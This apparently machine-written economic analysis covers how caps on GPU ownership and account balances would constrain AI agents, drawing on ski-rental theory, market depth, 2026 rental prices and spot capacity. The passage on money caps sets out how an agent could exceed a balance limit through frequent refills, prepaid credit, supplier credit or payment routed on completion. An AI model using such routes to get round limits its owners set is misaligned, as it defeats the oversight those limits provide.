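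MIT's *Competitive Analysis* (2006) derives the answer. Suppose the skier rents at first and buys on day *i*. The total cost is then (*i* − 1) + *s*. The worst luck is for day *i* to be the last day of skiing, because the skier has paid for the skis and gets only one day's use from them. In that case the ratio of the skier's cost to the lowest possible cost is

(*i* − 1 + *s*) / min(*i*, *s*).

For purchases up to day *s*, this ratio equals 1 + (*s* − 1)/*i*, so waiting lowers it. After day *s* it equals 1 + (*i* − 1)/*s*, so waiting raises it. The best day to buy is day *s*, when the rent paid has almost reached the purchase price. The ratio is then 2 − 1/*s*, so the skier never pays more than twice the best possible amount. If skis cost $10, the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, paying at most $19 when $10 would have been enough.

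Unlike skis, a GPU costs money to run after it is bought. Wang, Li and Liang (2013), in *To Reserve or Not to Reserve*, studied a similar choice, between renting servers at an ordinary hourly rate and paying a fee up front for a lower one. If the lower rate is a fraction *α* of the ordinary rate, the best guarantee is 2 − *α*. The illustrative GPU costs $0.50 an hour to run and $2.88 to rent, so *α* is about 0.17 and the guarantee is about 1.83. The agent should rent until owning would have saved it $30,000. At a saving of $2.38 an hour, that takes 525 days of constant use.

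An agent can do better if it randomizes its decision or has some idea of how long the need will last. Choosing the purchase date at random from a suitable distribution lowers the worst-case expected ratio for skis from 2 to about 1.58. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) models a skier who receives one signal at a random moment before the skiing ends. The signal carries no information except its timing, but it lowers the ratio to about 1.48 without the skier having to choose at random.

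An agent under an ownership cap of zero is like a skier who may never buy skis and must pay rent every day. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives an example in which skis cost $3 to buy or $1 a day to rent, and the skier will need them for one day with 80% probability and for five days with 20% probability. The best plan is to rent on the first day and buy on the second if still skiing, which costs $1.60 on average. Never buying costs $1.80 on average, so a ban on owning skis would raise this skier's expected cost by an eighth.

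The same comparison for a GPU in constant use gives the following costs, leaving out interest and resale value.

| Length of need | Rents throughout, as under a cap of zero | Knows the length and chooses the cheaper option | Does not know the length, rents for 525 days and then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| 2 years | $50,500 | $38,800 | $68,800 |
| 3 years | $75,700 | $43,100 | $73,100 |
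| 5 years | $126,100 | $51,900 | $81,900 |

The cap costs an agent most when its need is long and it knows this from the start. An agent that is unsure how long its need will last is unaffected for the first 525 days, because it would have rented anyway. If the need ends after two years, the cap saves this agent about $18,000 by preventing a purchase that would not have had time to pay off. If the need lasts three years, the cap costs it about $2,600, compared with about $32,600 for an agent that knew the duration from the start.

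The ski rental problem assumes that the buyer cannot resell. If the agent could sell its GPU at any moment for a fair price, it would not have to know how long it would need one. It could compare the rent with the user cost, and at the illustrative prices a busy agent would gain from owning almost immediately. The cap would then affect it much sooner than the table indicates. In practice a seller has to find a buyer and may have to accept a low price, so the cap probably takes effect later than it would with perfect resale but sooner than the table indicates.

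### When the cap also counts money

A cap that counts money as well as machines seems to close the gap, since an agent needs money to rent. If the agent's account may never hold more than $1,000, the agent cannot make a single payment of $30,000 for a burst. At $2.88 per GPU-hour, a full account pays for 347 GPU-hours before it is empty.

But the limit applies to the balance at any moment and not to the total that passes through the account. If the owner's bank or the agent's customers refill it every hour, the agent can spend $24,000 a day without ever holding more than $1,000. That pays for about 347 GPUs running continuously, at a cost of $8.8 million a year. In general, with a balance limit of *M* dollars, a rent of *r* dollars an hour and a full refill every *τ* hours, the number of GPUs the agent can keep running is

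*K* = *M* / (*rτ*).

Under a $1,000 cash limit, a daily refill would support only about 14 GPUs, while a refill every minute would support about 20,800 if the supplier accepted payment by the minute. The limit can therefore be strict or have almost no effect, depending on how quickly money comes in and how often the supplier requires payment.

Frequent refills also weaken the protection against losses that a small balance gives the owner. If $1,000 arrives automatically every hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for 48 hours over a weekend can cost $48,000.

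Prepayment lets the agent save up outside its account. Each hour it could buy $1,000 of credit from a cloud provider. After thirty hours it would have $30,000 of credit, enough to rent 10,400 GPUs for an hour, although its bank balance had never exceeded the limit. The reservations that Wang and colleagues studied work in a similar way. In 2013 a customer could pay Amazon $69 for the right to use a small server for a year at $0.039 an hour instead of $0.08. That right had value but did not appear in the customer's bank balance. A cap meant to prevent this kind of saving would have to count prepaid credit and reservations as assets.

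With credit, the agent doesn't have to save up. Armbrust and colleagues noted that Amazon offered computing without a contract to anyone with a credit card. If a supplier bills at the end of the month, an agent with an empty account can run up a $30,000 bill in an hour, and the supplier's credit limit restricts it more than the cap does. The agent could then pay the bill in thirty instalments of $1,000. Subtracting debts from assets would weaken the cap further, because an agent that owed $30,000 would appear to hold less and so have more room under the cap.

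Payment on completion has a similar effect. Suppose a customer offers $30,800 for an analysis that takes $30,000 of rented computing, and the cloud provider agrees to be paid when the work is finished. The customer could then pay $30,000 directly to the provider and $800 to the agent. The agent would have used 10,400 GPUs, but its account would show only an $800 deposit.

An owner can rule out all these arrangements by forbidding credit and prepayment, requiring every payment to go through the account, and refilling the account only once a day. The agent could then spend no more than $1,000 a day after its first day. This is in effect a spending cap, because the refill schedule sets the limit.

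## Market depth: how much an agent can hire before prices rise

In the burst example, an agent rented 10,400 GPUs for an hour and paid $2.88 for each, the same price as for one. This was possible only with enough market depth, which is how much a renter can hire at once before the price rises noticeably or supply runs out. Premise 3, that the agent can hire as many units as it needs, depends on market depth, and it was false for many people looking for GPUs for several months of 2026.

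### Tightness, depth and resiliency

Economists call a financial market liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Albert Kyle, in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), divided liquidity into tightness, depth and resiliency. Tightness is the cost of buying something and promptly selling it again, roughly the gap between buying and selling prices. Depth is the size of the order needed to move the price by a given amount. Resiliency is how fast the price recovers after an order that reflects no new information moves it.

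Tightness, depth and resiliency each have a counterpart in GPU rental. Tightness matters to an agent that has hired too much, because it loses the difference between the rent it owes and the rent someone else will pay to take over the lease. Depth determines what a large hire costs. Resiliency is how soon rents fall back afterward, which depends on how fast suppliers can add machines.

In Kyle's model, one trader knows what a share is really worth and others buy and sell at random. A dealer who sees only their combined net purchases, *y*, sets the price at

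*p* = *p*₀ + *λy*.

Kyle's lambda, *λ*, measures price impact, and depth is 1/*λ*. With a single round of trading, *λ* = *σ*ᵥ/(2*σ*ᵤ), where *σ*ᵥ is the dealer's uncertainty about the share's value and *σ*ᵤ is the typical size of the random trading. The dealer raises the price in response to purchases because a big order may come from the trader who knows that the share is cheap. Heavy random trading hides that trader's orders, so an order of a given size moves the price less.

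The straight-line form also works for renting as a first approximation, but prices rise for a different reason. A cloud provider charges more because it has few machines left and other people want them, regardless of what the agent knows about their value. An unused GPU-hour is also lost, while a share can be kept and sold later. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a design for a commodity market in inference (the running of trained models), points out that nobody can store inference, so the price has to adjust when demand changes. An agent can reserve machines in advance, but it can't save up GPU-hours in a quiet month to use in a busy one.

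### What a large renter pays

Let *R* now be the number of GPUs the agent hires at one time. Suppose the rent is *r*₀ when it hires almost none and rises by *k* with each GPU it adds. It then pays *r*₀ + *kR* for each GPU, and its hourly bill is *r*₀*R* + *kR*². Hiring one more adds

*r*₀ + 2*kR*

to the bill. The agent pays *r*₀ + *kR* for the extra GPU itself, and the higher rent on the *R* GPUs it was already hiring costs it another *kR*.

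If the agent is renting, one more unit of allowance under the ownership cap saves it this amount minus the user cost. The shadow price is therefore *r*₀ + 2*kR* − *c*, whereas for a small renter it cannot exceed the rental premium. The figures below assume a user cost of $1.63 and a rent that starts at $2.88 and rises by 1% of that starting rent for every 1,000 GPUs rented.

| GPUs hired | Rent per GPU-hour | Added cost of one more GPU, per hour | Shadow price per hour |
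|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.91 | $2.94 | $1.31 |
| 10,000 | $3.17 | $3.46 | $1.83 |
| 100,000 | $5.76 | $8.64 | $7.01 |

An agent hiring 100,000 GPUs would gain more than five times as much from a slightly higher cap as one hiring 1,000. The cap therefore constrains larger agents more, and a regulator is likely to worry about those agents most.

A rising rent also changes the effect of tightening the cap. The agent in the earlier example wanted a hundred GPUs and used 57 whether its cap was fifty or zero. Suppose another agent, with the same elasticity of 1, would own 100,000 GPUs if it could. At a constant rent, it would use about 56,600 under any cap below that. With the rising rent, it would behave as follows.

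| Ownership cap | GPUs rented | GPUs in use | Rent per GPU-hour | Shadow price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | – | $0 |
| 50,000 | 3,200 | 53,200 | $2.97 | $1.43 |
| 10,000 | 26,800 | 36,800 | $3.65 | $2.80 |
| 0 | 33,800 | 33,800 | $3.85 | $3.20 |

As the ownership cap falls, the agent rents more GPUs, which raises the rental price it pays. Lowering the cap from 50,000 GPUs to zero cuts the agent's use by more than a third, so an ownership cap could hold it to about 34,000 GPUs.

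These figures probably overstate the effect, because they hold the user cost at $1.63 however many GPUs the agent buys, though large purchases also raise prices. According to *AI Token Futures Market*, the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. Paying $40,000 instead of $30,000 would raise the user cost in the example to about $2.01. The agent might also hire in stages, fixing the rent on each batch before hiring the next. It would then pay the higher rent only on later batches, and one more GPU would cost it *r*₀ + *kR*.

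### GPU rents in 2026

Rents for newer GPUs rose steeply for most of 2026 and began to fall in the autumn. The investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's index for the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The H200 figures below for those dates are implied by the gap he reported between the B200 and the older H200. The later figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe. The report gives Ornn's prices for 23 November and the percentage each had fallen from its peak, which together imply the peak prices.

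| GPU | Early March | Mid-April | Peak | 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about $2.03 | about $3.15 | about $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 |
| B200 | $2.31 | $4.95 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 |
| B300 | – | – | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 |

At the purchase price used earlier, the user cost of a B200 is about $3.33 an hour. In early March an agent could rent one for a dollar less, so an ownership cap would have cost it nothing. Eight months later, renting would have cost the agent about $6.60 an hour more than owning.

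Rents for the older H100 changed less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rent on a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers and arranges some rentals itself, so it sees deals that outsiders do not. By late November, according to EconoTimes, H100s rented for $2.95.

Signs of surplus appeared within a few weeks of the peak. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Three days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had hired. One is a well-known company that earns tens of millions of dollars a month, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much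 GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026). Such companies signed long contracts while GPUs were scarce and have to keep paying when their training runs pause. SpaceX, which rents out a very large fleet of GPUs, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

EconoTimes reported that the B200's rent rose by 4.7% and the H200's by 14.7% in the same week that these reports began. The two accounts can be reconciled because EconoTimes compared 28 November with a week earlier, while Cailianshe compared 23 November with the peaks. EconoTimes' figures imply a B200 rent of $9.09 on 21 November, almost the same as Ornn's price on 23 November. If the two series are comparable, the B200's rent had fallen by about 9% and then regained half of the loss.

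Other disagreements arise because the indexes count different things. Ornn uses completed rentals. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an average of prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces, with a survey of contract prices added for the H100. Ornn estimated a discount for longer contracts, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that they were not always cheaper than hiring on demand, because some firms would pay extra to be sure of having GPUs. An agent that relies on a single published rental price could therefore badly misjudge what it would pay.

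An agent might not need to rent GPUs at all, because many agents need only a model's output, which they can buy by the token. Token prices fell while GPU rents rose. Parekh puts the rise in B200 rents since late August at 48% and the fall in Anthropic's token prices at 49%. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI, and argues that the industry is selling AI for less than it costs to provide. While that lasts, an agent avoids most of the rise in rents unless it wants to train a model or run one that no company offers.

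### How many GPUs a renter could get

Prices alone don't show how many GPUs a renter could hire. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Yet in May, Anthropic rented more than 220,000 GPUs in one deal for all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's supercomputer in Memphis. ActuIA's *Anthropic rents Colossus 1* reported that the GPUs would be available in less than a month.

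The difference is that SpaceX had a large fleet it was barely using, with utilisation that ActuIA had put at 11% a few weeks earlier. A single owner with idle machines and a reason to rent them out can supply more than the rest of the market combined, but a renter can't count on finding such an owner when it needs one. In the 2019 IceCube experiment, by comparison, three cloud companies had about 51,000 GPUs free between them.

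The rents in these deals were high. *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition*, an analysis of the competition among AI developers, reports that Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for 220,000 GPUs and Google paid SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000. At 730 hours a month, that is about $7.80 per GPU-hour for Anthropic and $11.50 for Google. Part of the difference may come from the chips, since Colossus 1 includes many older ones.

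Large renters sometimes pay less per GPU than small ones, which is the opposite of the formula's assumption. Before SpaceX cut its prices, small Blackwell customers paid about $15 an hour, while Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. According to SemiAnalysis, providers like big, long contracts because they need fewer salespeople to fill a data centre and can borrow against the promised rent. However, SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports that large amounts of capacity available soon can cost up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt of power, about four times the $12 billion it calculates from a rent of $3 per GPU-hour. The formula with a rising rent therefore fits an agent that suddenly needs many GPUs better than one that signs a contract years ahead.

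SpaceX's next offer provides a rough check on the assumed price impact of 1% per 1,000 GPUs. SpaceX was seeking tenants for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had reportedly decided not to keep, although Elon Musk has said that Anthropic wants to rent more from SpaceX overall. The asking rent was about $5, or 23% below the market price of $6.53. If the whole discount was due to the size of the offer, the price impact would be about 0.5% per 1,000 GPUs. But the GPUs were for delivery in early 2027, when SpaceX and others expect many new chips, so size probably explains only part of the discount.

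Even 100,000 GPUs is a small order compared with the total number of chips. JPMorgan estimated in June, according to Parekh, that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, so 100,000 is about 0.6% of 2026 shipments. Depth was low in the spring because people had already committed nearly all the chips. It can recover within weeks if someone has idle machines, but otherwise renters have to wait for new ones. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic may also return capacity to the market fairly quickly. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reported that after early 2027 the contract can end on 90 days' notice.

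### When suppliers ration instead of raising prices

A low posted rent is little use to an agent if no GPUs are available at that price. SemiAnalysis found that providers usually fix a price for on-demand GPUs, which customers can start and stop at will, and change it only occasionally. Between changes, rising demand leaves fewer machines available. SemiAnalysis' price history for the H100 illustrates this.

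| Month in 2026 | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

The shortage did not appear in the composite index. This may be partly because SemiAnalysis gives more weight to the largest clouds and carries a provider's last price forward for a limited time when new data are missing. Over the same two months, negotiated one-year contracts became about a third more expensive. At Amazon, in a market where the price moves with demand, some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s while Ornn's index was still below $5.

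Suppliers may ration GPUs by putting customers in a queue. In early 2026, the wait for new Blackwell machines extended into June or July. Suppliers may also set quotas, as cloud companies commonly do for new accounts, so that a customer can run only a few GPUs until the company agrees to more. Or they may rent only to customers who commit for a long time, which nearly shuts out an agent that needs GPUs for an afternoon. SemiAnalysis reported that most large GPU clouds wanted contracts of at least a year, that some of the biggest no longer rented out single servers, and that they could ask for larger prepayments than before.

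In the model, rationing puts a ceiling on *R*. If the agent can find only *Q* GPUs and would gladly hire more at the posted rent, its shadow price is

*v*′(*O* + *Q*) − *c*.

The formula no longer includes the rent, just as when there was no rental market. The small agent from the earlier example, with a cap of ten GPUs, wants to rent 47 more at $2.88. If it can find only twenty, the last GPU it uses is worth $5.43 an hour and the shadow price is $3.80, compared with $1.25 when it could rent all 47. If it finds none, the shadow price is $14.67, the same as if renting were illegal.

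An agent looking for on-demand H100s in March 2026 was in roughly this position. An ownership cap would have constrained it tightly, even though the published rent had hardly moved since the autumn. Removing the cap might not have helped at once, because buyers also faced higher server prices and long delivery times. Agents that would have bought GPUs a year earlier lost the most from not owning them. Agents that already had leases were much better off. SemiAnalysis noted that customers were refusing to give up on-demand machines, and that some renters were dividing their clusters and subletting the parts.

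### Compute futures and an immature market

In mature commodity markets, buyers can use futures contracts to fix the price of a large purchase months ahead. CME Group, which runs exchanges for oil, grain and other commodities, has been trying to offer this for GPU rents. Its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out one contract for the H100 GPU and one for the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for an average month. Traders would be able to fix a rent up to 36 months ahead. CME planned to open trading on 5 October 2026, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

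CME missed its 5 October target for launching compute futures. In August the CFTC had asked for public comment on whether and how exchanges should list such contracts, and Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that CME would not have approval by early October. By 29 October the CFTC had received more than a hundred responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, reports that ICE and Architect are developing rival contracts based on other price indexes, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a further plan that Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced in September.

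The CFTC's questions about computing derivatives are better evidence of market depth than the contracts are. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the commission takes the preliminary view that the market is fragmented, that most prices come from private deals between two parties, and that dominant firms may have considerable power over prices. It thinks computing may not yet be standardised or liquid enough for futures. It also asks how much computing people buy in each type of rental, how many separate parties trade, and how to estimate "deliverable supply", the amount sellers could provide under a contract. Deliverable supply is close to what an agent, or someone regulating one, would need to know about depth. Since the CFTC is asking the public for help estimating it, a reliable estimate probably doesn't exist yet.

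Dina (2026) observes in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that two companies can pay very different rents for the same capacity without either knowing. Futures could make rents easier to compare, but *AI Token Futures Market* notes that a new generation of GPUs arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a 36-month contract could be obsolete before the contract ends. It also notes that Nvidia's market share of more than 80% gives the company great influence over prices.

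Even a successful futures market would not guarantee an agent any GPUs, because CME's contracts settle in cash. Suppose an agent bought futures covering a thousand GPUs for a month at $2.88 per GPU-hour and the index then rose to $5.00. It would receive about $1.5 million, enough to cover the increase in rent, but it still couldn't rent the GPUs if suppliers had sold out.

### Many agents hiring at once

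An agent that hires fifty GPUs can ignore its own effect on the rent, but a million such agents together cannot hire fifty each without affecting it. Suppose *N* agents each hire *h* GPUs. The rent is then *r*₀ + *kNh*, yet an agent deciding whether to hire one more sees its own bill rise by only

*r*₀ + *kNh* + *kh*.

The last term is the tiny increase in rent on the agent's own GPUs. The agent does not pay the increase it causes for everyone else.

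The agents here are like the small one in the earlier example, each with an ownership cap of zero and an elasticity of 1. The rent again starts at $2.88, and it rises by 1% of that amount for every 1,000 GPUs the agents hire in total.

| Number of agents | Rent per GPU-hour | GPUs per agent | GPUs hired in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.88 | 57 | 57 |
| 1,000 | $4.04 | 40 | 40,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $70 | 2.3 | 2.3 million |

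A thousand small agents push the rent higher than one agent a thousand times their size, which would stop at 33,800 GPUs and a rent of $3.85. The large agent holds back because it pays for the whole increase it causes. The figures for a million agents extrapolate a straight line much further than any evidence supports, and over several years suppliers would respond by adding machines. In the short run, though, someone who tested the market with one agent would conclude that renting replaces ownership fairly well, and that conclusion would not hold for a million agents.

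If a million agents each wanted a hundred GPUs, they would need 100 million, about six years of shipments at the 2026 rate. Removing the ownership cap would not meet that demand. When agents together want far more chips than exist, total supply limits how many they can use, and ownership caps mostly affect which agents get chips and how much they pay.

The timing of agents' demand matters as much as the number of agents. Suppose a million agents each need one GPU 1% of the time, at independent times. About 10,000 will be hiring at any given moment, rarely more than a few hundred above or below that, so the rent stays close to $3.17. If the same event makes them all want a GPU in the same hour, they need a million GPUs. The formula then gives a rent of $31.68, though in practice suppliers would probably run out first.

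AI agents may be more likely than people to act at the same time, since many of them run on the same few models and would respond similarly to the same news. No one seems to have measured this in GPU rental. Tunguz found that every major model release between September 2025 and April 2026 came just before or during a jump in B200 rents. Many users starting new work at once could explain this pattern, but developers also need GPUs to serve a model they have just launched, and if rents were rising generally, some releases would coincide with jumps anyway. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the demand in early 2026 to software that runs many agents continuously and in parallel. If so, the agents that an ownership cap pushes into the rental market would compete mainly with other agents.

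## Spot pricing and capacity that can be withdrawn

Cloud companies keep spare machines for busy periods and rent them out cheaply as spot capacity, on terms that let them take the machines back at short notice. Spot rents can be low enough to eliminate the rental premium, in which case an ownership cap costs an agent little. But the agent may lose its machines in the middle of a job. Someone other than the agent can therefore stop it running, which may be the best argument for limiting what agents own.

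### Reserved, on-demand and spot rental

A customer who reserves machines pays for a fixed term that starts on an agreed date. An on-demand customer starts a machine when one is free, pays a posted hourly rate and can stop at any time. A spot customer pays much less, but the provider can end the rental at any moment. The terms below come from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*.

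| Form of rental | Price | When the provider can take the machine back | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved (Amazon's Capacity Blocks) | Set at booking and paid up front | At the end of the term, which can last six months | The customer knows the end date from the start |
| On-demand | Posted hourly rate | Mainly for maintenance | One hour for GPU machines at Google |
| Spot | Up to 91% below on-demand at Google | At any time | Two minutes at Amazon; up to 30 seconds at Google, or 120 seconds more on request |

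Guaranteed capacity is expensive to rent. The Miami Herald reported that from July 2026 Amazon would charge $14.04 an hour for each reserved B300, almost five times the owner's cost of about $2.89 given earlier. Reserved H200s cost $5.97 an hour.

### How Amazon sets the spot price

When Amazon introduced spot rental in late 2009, it described the price as the result of an auction. Suppose Amazon had three spare machines and five customers bid 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3 cents an hour. The three highest bidders would each get a machine and pay 5 cents, the highest losing bid. If an on-demand customer then needed a machine, Amazon would take one from the customer who had bid 6 cents, and the price for the other two would rise to 6 cents. A new spot bid of 9 cents would displace the same customer.

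Customers' bids probably had little effect on Amazon's spot prices most of the time. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013) studied 64 price histories covering eight kinds of machine, four regions and two operating systems. Prices nearly always stayed within a narrow band, and the band was the same fraction of the on-demand price across many kinds of machine. Customers bidding independently for different machines on different continents would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The prices also had no weekly cycle, although use of three other clouds had a strong one.

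Amazon did not publish its pricing method, so Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues had to infer it from outside. They concluded that Amazon was drawing a hidden minimum price at random from within the band. In their model, each price change equals −0.7 times the previous change plus random noise, and simulated auctions using this rule reproduced the shape of Amazon's data. Prices rose above the band only 2% of the time, and real bids probably set them then. The researchers suggested that a random minimum could hide how little demand there was for the spare machines.

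Amazon abolished bidding for spot instances in late 2017. Chelupati and Pary explain in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that the price now adjusts over days and weeks to supply and demand for spare capacity, and that customers pay the current price. Customers can still set a maximum, which defaults to the on-demand price. Wolski, Krintz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing* that Amazon has not disclosed the formula it uses to set the price.

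An agent can learn less about scarcity from a steadier price. *Can't Be Late* (Wu, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tracked spot GPUs in nine Amazon zones (groups of data centres) for three months. Prices varied by only about 5% in an average week, while availability could fall from 100% to zero within hours. When spare machines run short, Amazon mostly takes back rented ones and barely changes the price, so a low spot price, like a low on-demand rate, does not mean that an agent can find a machine.

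### What happens in an interruption

Amazon interrupts a spot rental when it needs the capacity, when the price passes the customer's maximum, or when it can no longer meet a condition the customer set, such as keeping a group of machines together. According to AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions*, customers who set a maximum price lose their machines more often. Amazon can still reclaim the capacity even if the maximum is high.

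Google begins an interruption by changing a value that programs on the machine can read. If the customer has asked for advance notice, the program has 120 seconds to react. Google then tells the operating system to shut down, allows it up to 30 seconds, and cuts the machine off if it is still running. Google does not tell the customer why it interrupted the machine.

### The cost of an interruption

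An agent can limit its losses by saving its work at regular intervals and resuming from the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Let *C* be the time one save takes, *T* the interval between saves and *μ* the average time between interruptions. The agent spends about *C*/*T* of its time saving. An interruption comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work once every *μ*. The fraction of time lost is therefore

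*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*μ*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives the interval that loses least:

*T* = √(2*Cμ*).

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to a 1974 paper by Young. Daly later refined it to include recovery time, and it is usually named after both men. At the best interval, the agent loses as much time to saving as to repeating work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that the rule is a good first approximation for any pattern of interruptions, as long as saving and recovery are quick compared with the time between interruptions.

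Suppose a save takes two minutes and interruptions come every ten hours on average. The agent should save every √(2 × 2 × 600), or about 49 minutes, and it loses about 8% of its time. If the spot price is $1.50 an hour, each hour of useful work costs $1.50/0.92, or about $1.63. This equals the user cost of the illustrative GPU, so an agent that could always rent on these terms would pay no more than if it owned the GPU.

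Restarting adds to the cost. In *SkyNomad*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that starting a new machine, installing software and loading the saved work took about six minutes. They also found that typical spot rentals lasted from under an hour in some places to over 20 hours in others. The figures below include a six-minute restart and again assume a $1.50 spot price.

| Average time between interruptions | Best interval between saves | Time lost, including restarts | Real price per useful hour |
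|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 36% | $2.34 |
| 10 hours | 49 minutes | 9% | $1.65 |
| 20 hours | 69 minutes | 6% | $1.60 |

The one-hour row is approximate, because saving and restarting are no longer short compared with the time between interruptions. Even so, the spot machine is cheaper than the $2.88 on-demand rate.

Advance notice can reduce the loss further, because the agent can save once more before the machine stops. But a two-minute save takes longer than the 30 seconds' notice Google gives, and it would use up all of Amazon's notice, which AWS sends on a "best effort" basis. An agent that relied only on notice could lose all its work since it started.

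### Work that cannot stop and resume

Training a model is easy to interrupt, since the program can save the model and continue later on another machine. So is processing a large pile of documents, because the agent only has to record which ones it has finished. Other work has to start again from the beginning, perhaps because the software has no way to save its state. If interruptions are equally likely at every moment, a job that needs *L* uninterrupted hours takes on average

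*μ*(exp(*L*/*μ*) − 1)

hours, counting failed attempts. With an interruption every ten hours, a ten-hour job takes about 17 hours and costs $2.58 per useful hour on the $1.50 machine. A 24-hour job takes about 100 hours, which raises the cost to $6.26. Any job longer than about 12 hours would be cheaper on demand.

Saving progress doesn't help with some tasks. An agent that answers customers or steers a robot has to respond at once, and a saved file is no use to a customer who calls while the agent is offline. An agent may also repeat actions it took in the outside world after its last save. If it sends twenty payments and then loses its machine, it may send them again when it resumes, unless it checks with the bank first.

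Wu and colleagues found that either all or none of the machines in a cluster were available more than 94% of the time. This pattern helps jobs that need many machines at once, because interruptions that hit the whole group are much less frequent than independent ones would be. If 16 machines were interrupted independently, each every ten hours on average, the job would lose one about every 38 minutes. A group interruption, however, leaves the agent with no machines.

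### Why spot machines disappear together

Data on interruptions are scarce. *Opportunistic Scheduling for Optimal Spot Instance Savings in the Cloud* (2026) reports that Amazon publishes only a coarse rating and Google publishes nothing, though Google now offers customers past interruption rates, according to its documentation. Researchers therefore collect their own data by repeatedly trying to rent. Li and colleagues tried every ten minutes for 14 days to get 16 spot H100s in each of 13 Google zones, which cost them about $9,000.

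Availability varied by zone. One zone had machines free only at night, and another had plenty in the first week but none in the second. In a third, 90% of interruptions fell within 85 hours of a 15-day period. If that zone's interruptions came every ten hours on average, they would come every 2.6 hours in the bad stretches and every 76 hours otherwise. By the Young-Daly rule, the $1.50 machine would effectively cost about $1.78 an hour in the bad stretches and $1.55 in the calm ones. This difference is modest, and the greater risk is having no machine at all.

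Demand from other customers is the most likely reason for the clustering, because spot capacity is what full-price customers aren't using. Google Cloud's *Create and use Spot VMs* advises customers to run large spot clusters on nights and weekends, when data centres are generally less busy. It also warns that after a partial outage Google may reclaim many spot machines at once to make room for displaced full-price customers. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it, because providers don't publish the reason for each interruption.

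Spot capacity is often least dependable when a public event makes an agent need extra machines, because full-price customers are competing for them for the same reason. Li and colleagues found only one steady zone, and its price was four times the lowest spot price, close to the on-demand rate.

### Meeting a deadline on spot machines

An agent with a deadline can use spot machines while they are available and pay the on-demand rate when it has to. Wu and colleagues studied when to switch. Under a simple "greedy" rule, the agent uses spot machines whenever it can and otherwise waits. It switches permanently to an on-demand machine when the time left is less than the time needed for the remaining work plus two restarts. The rule's weakness is that an agent that waits too long early on must do most of its work at the on-demand rate.

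Their alternative, Uniform Progress, spreads the work evenly over the time available. If the job falls behind schedule and no spot machine is free, the agent rents on demand until the job catches up. The researchers tested both rules on recorded spot availability, starting a 48-hour job with a 60-hour deadline at hundreds of random moments. Under the greedy rule, 17.2 hours of the work ran on spot machines, compared with 22.9 under Uniform Progress and 27.4 under a scheduler given future availability in advance.

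They then ran three real workloads against recorded interruptions, with spot machines available 70% to 90% of the time.

| Job | Spot discount | Saving with a tight deadline | Saving with a loose deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 67% | 41% | 48% |
| Bioinformatics | 91% | 63% | 84% |
| Data analysis | 55% | 27% | 32% |

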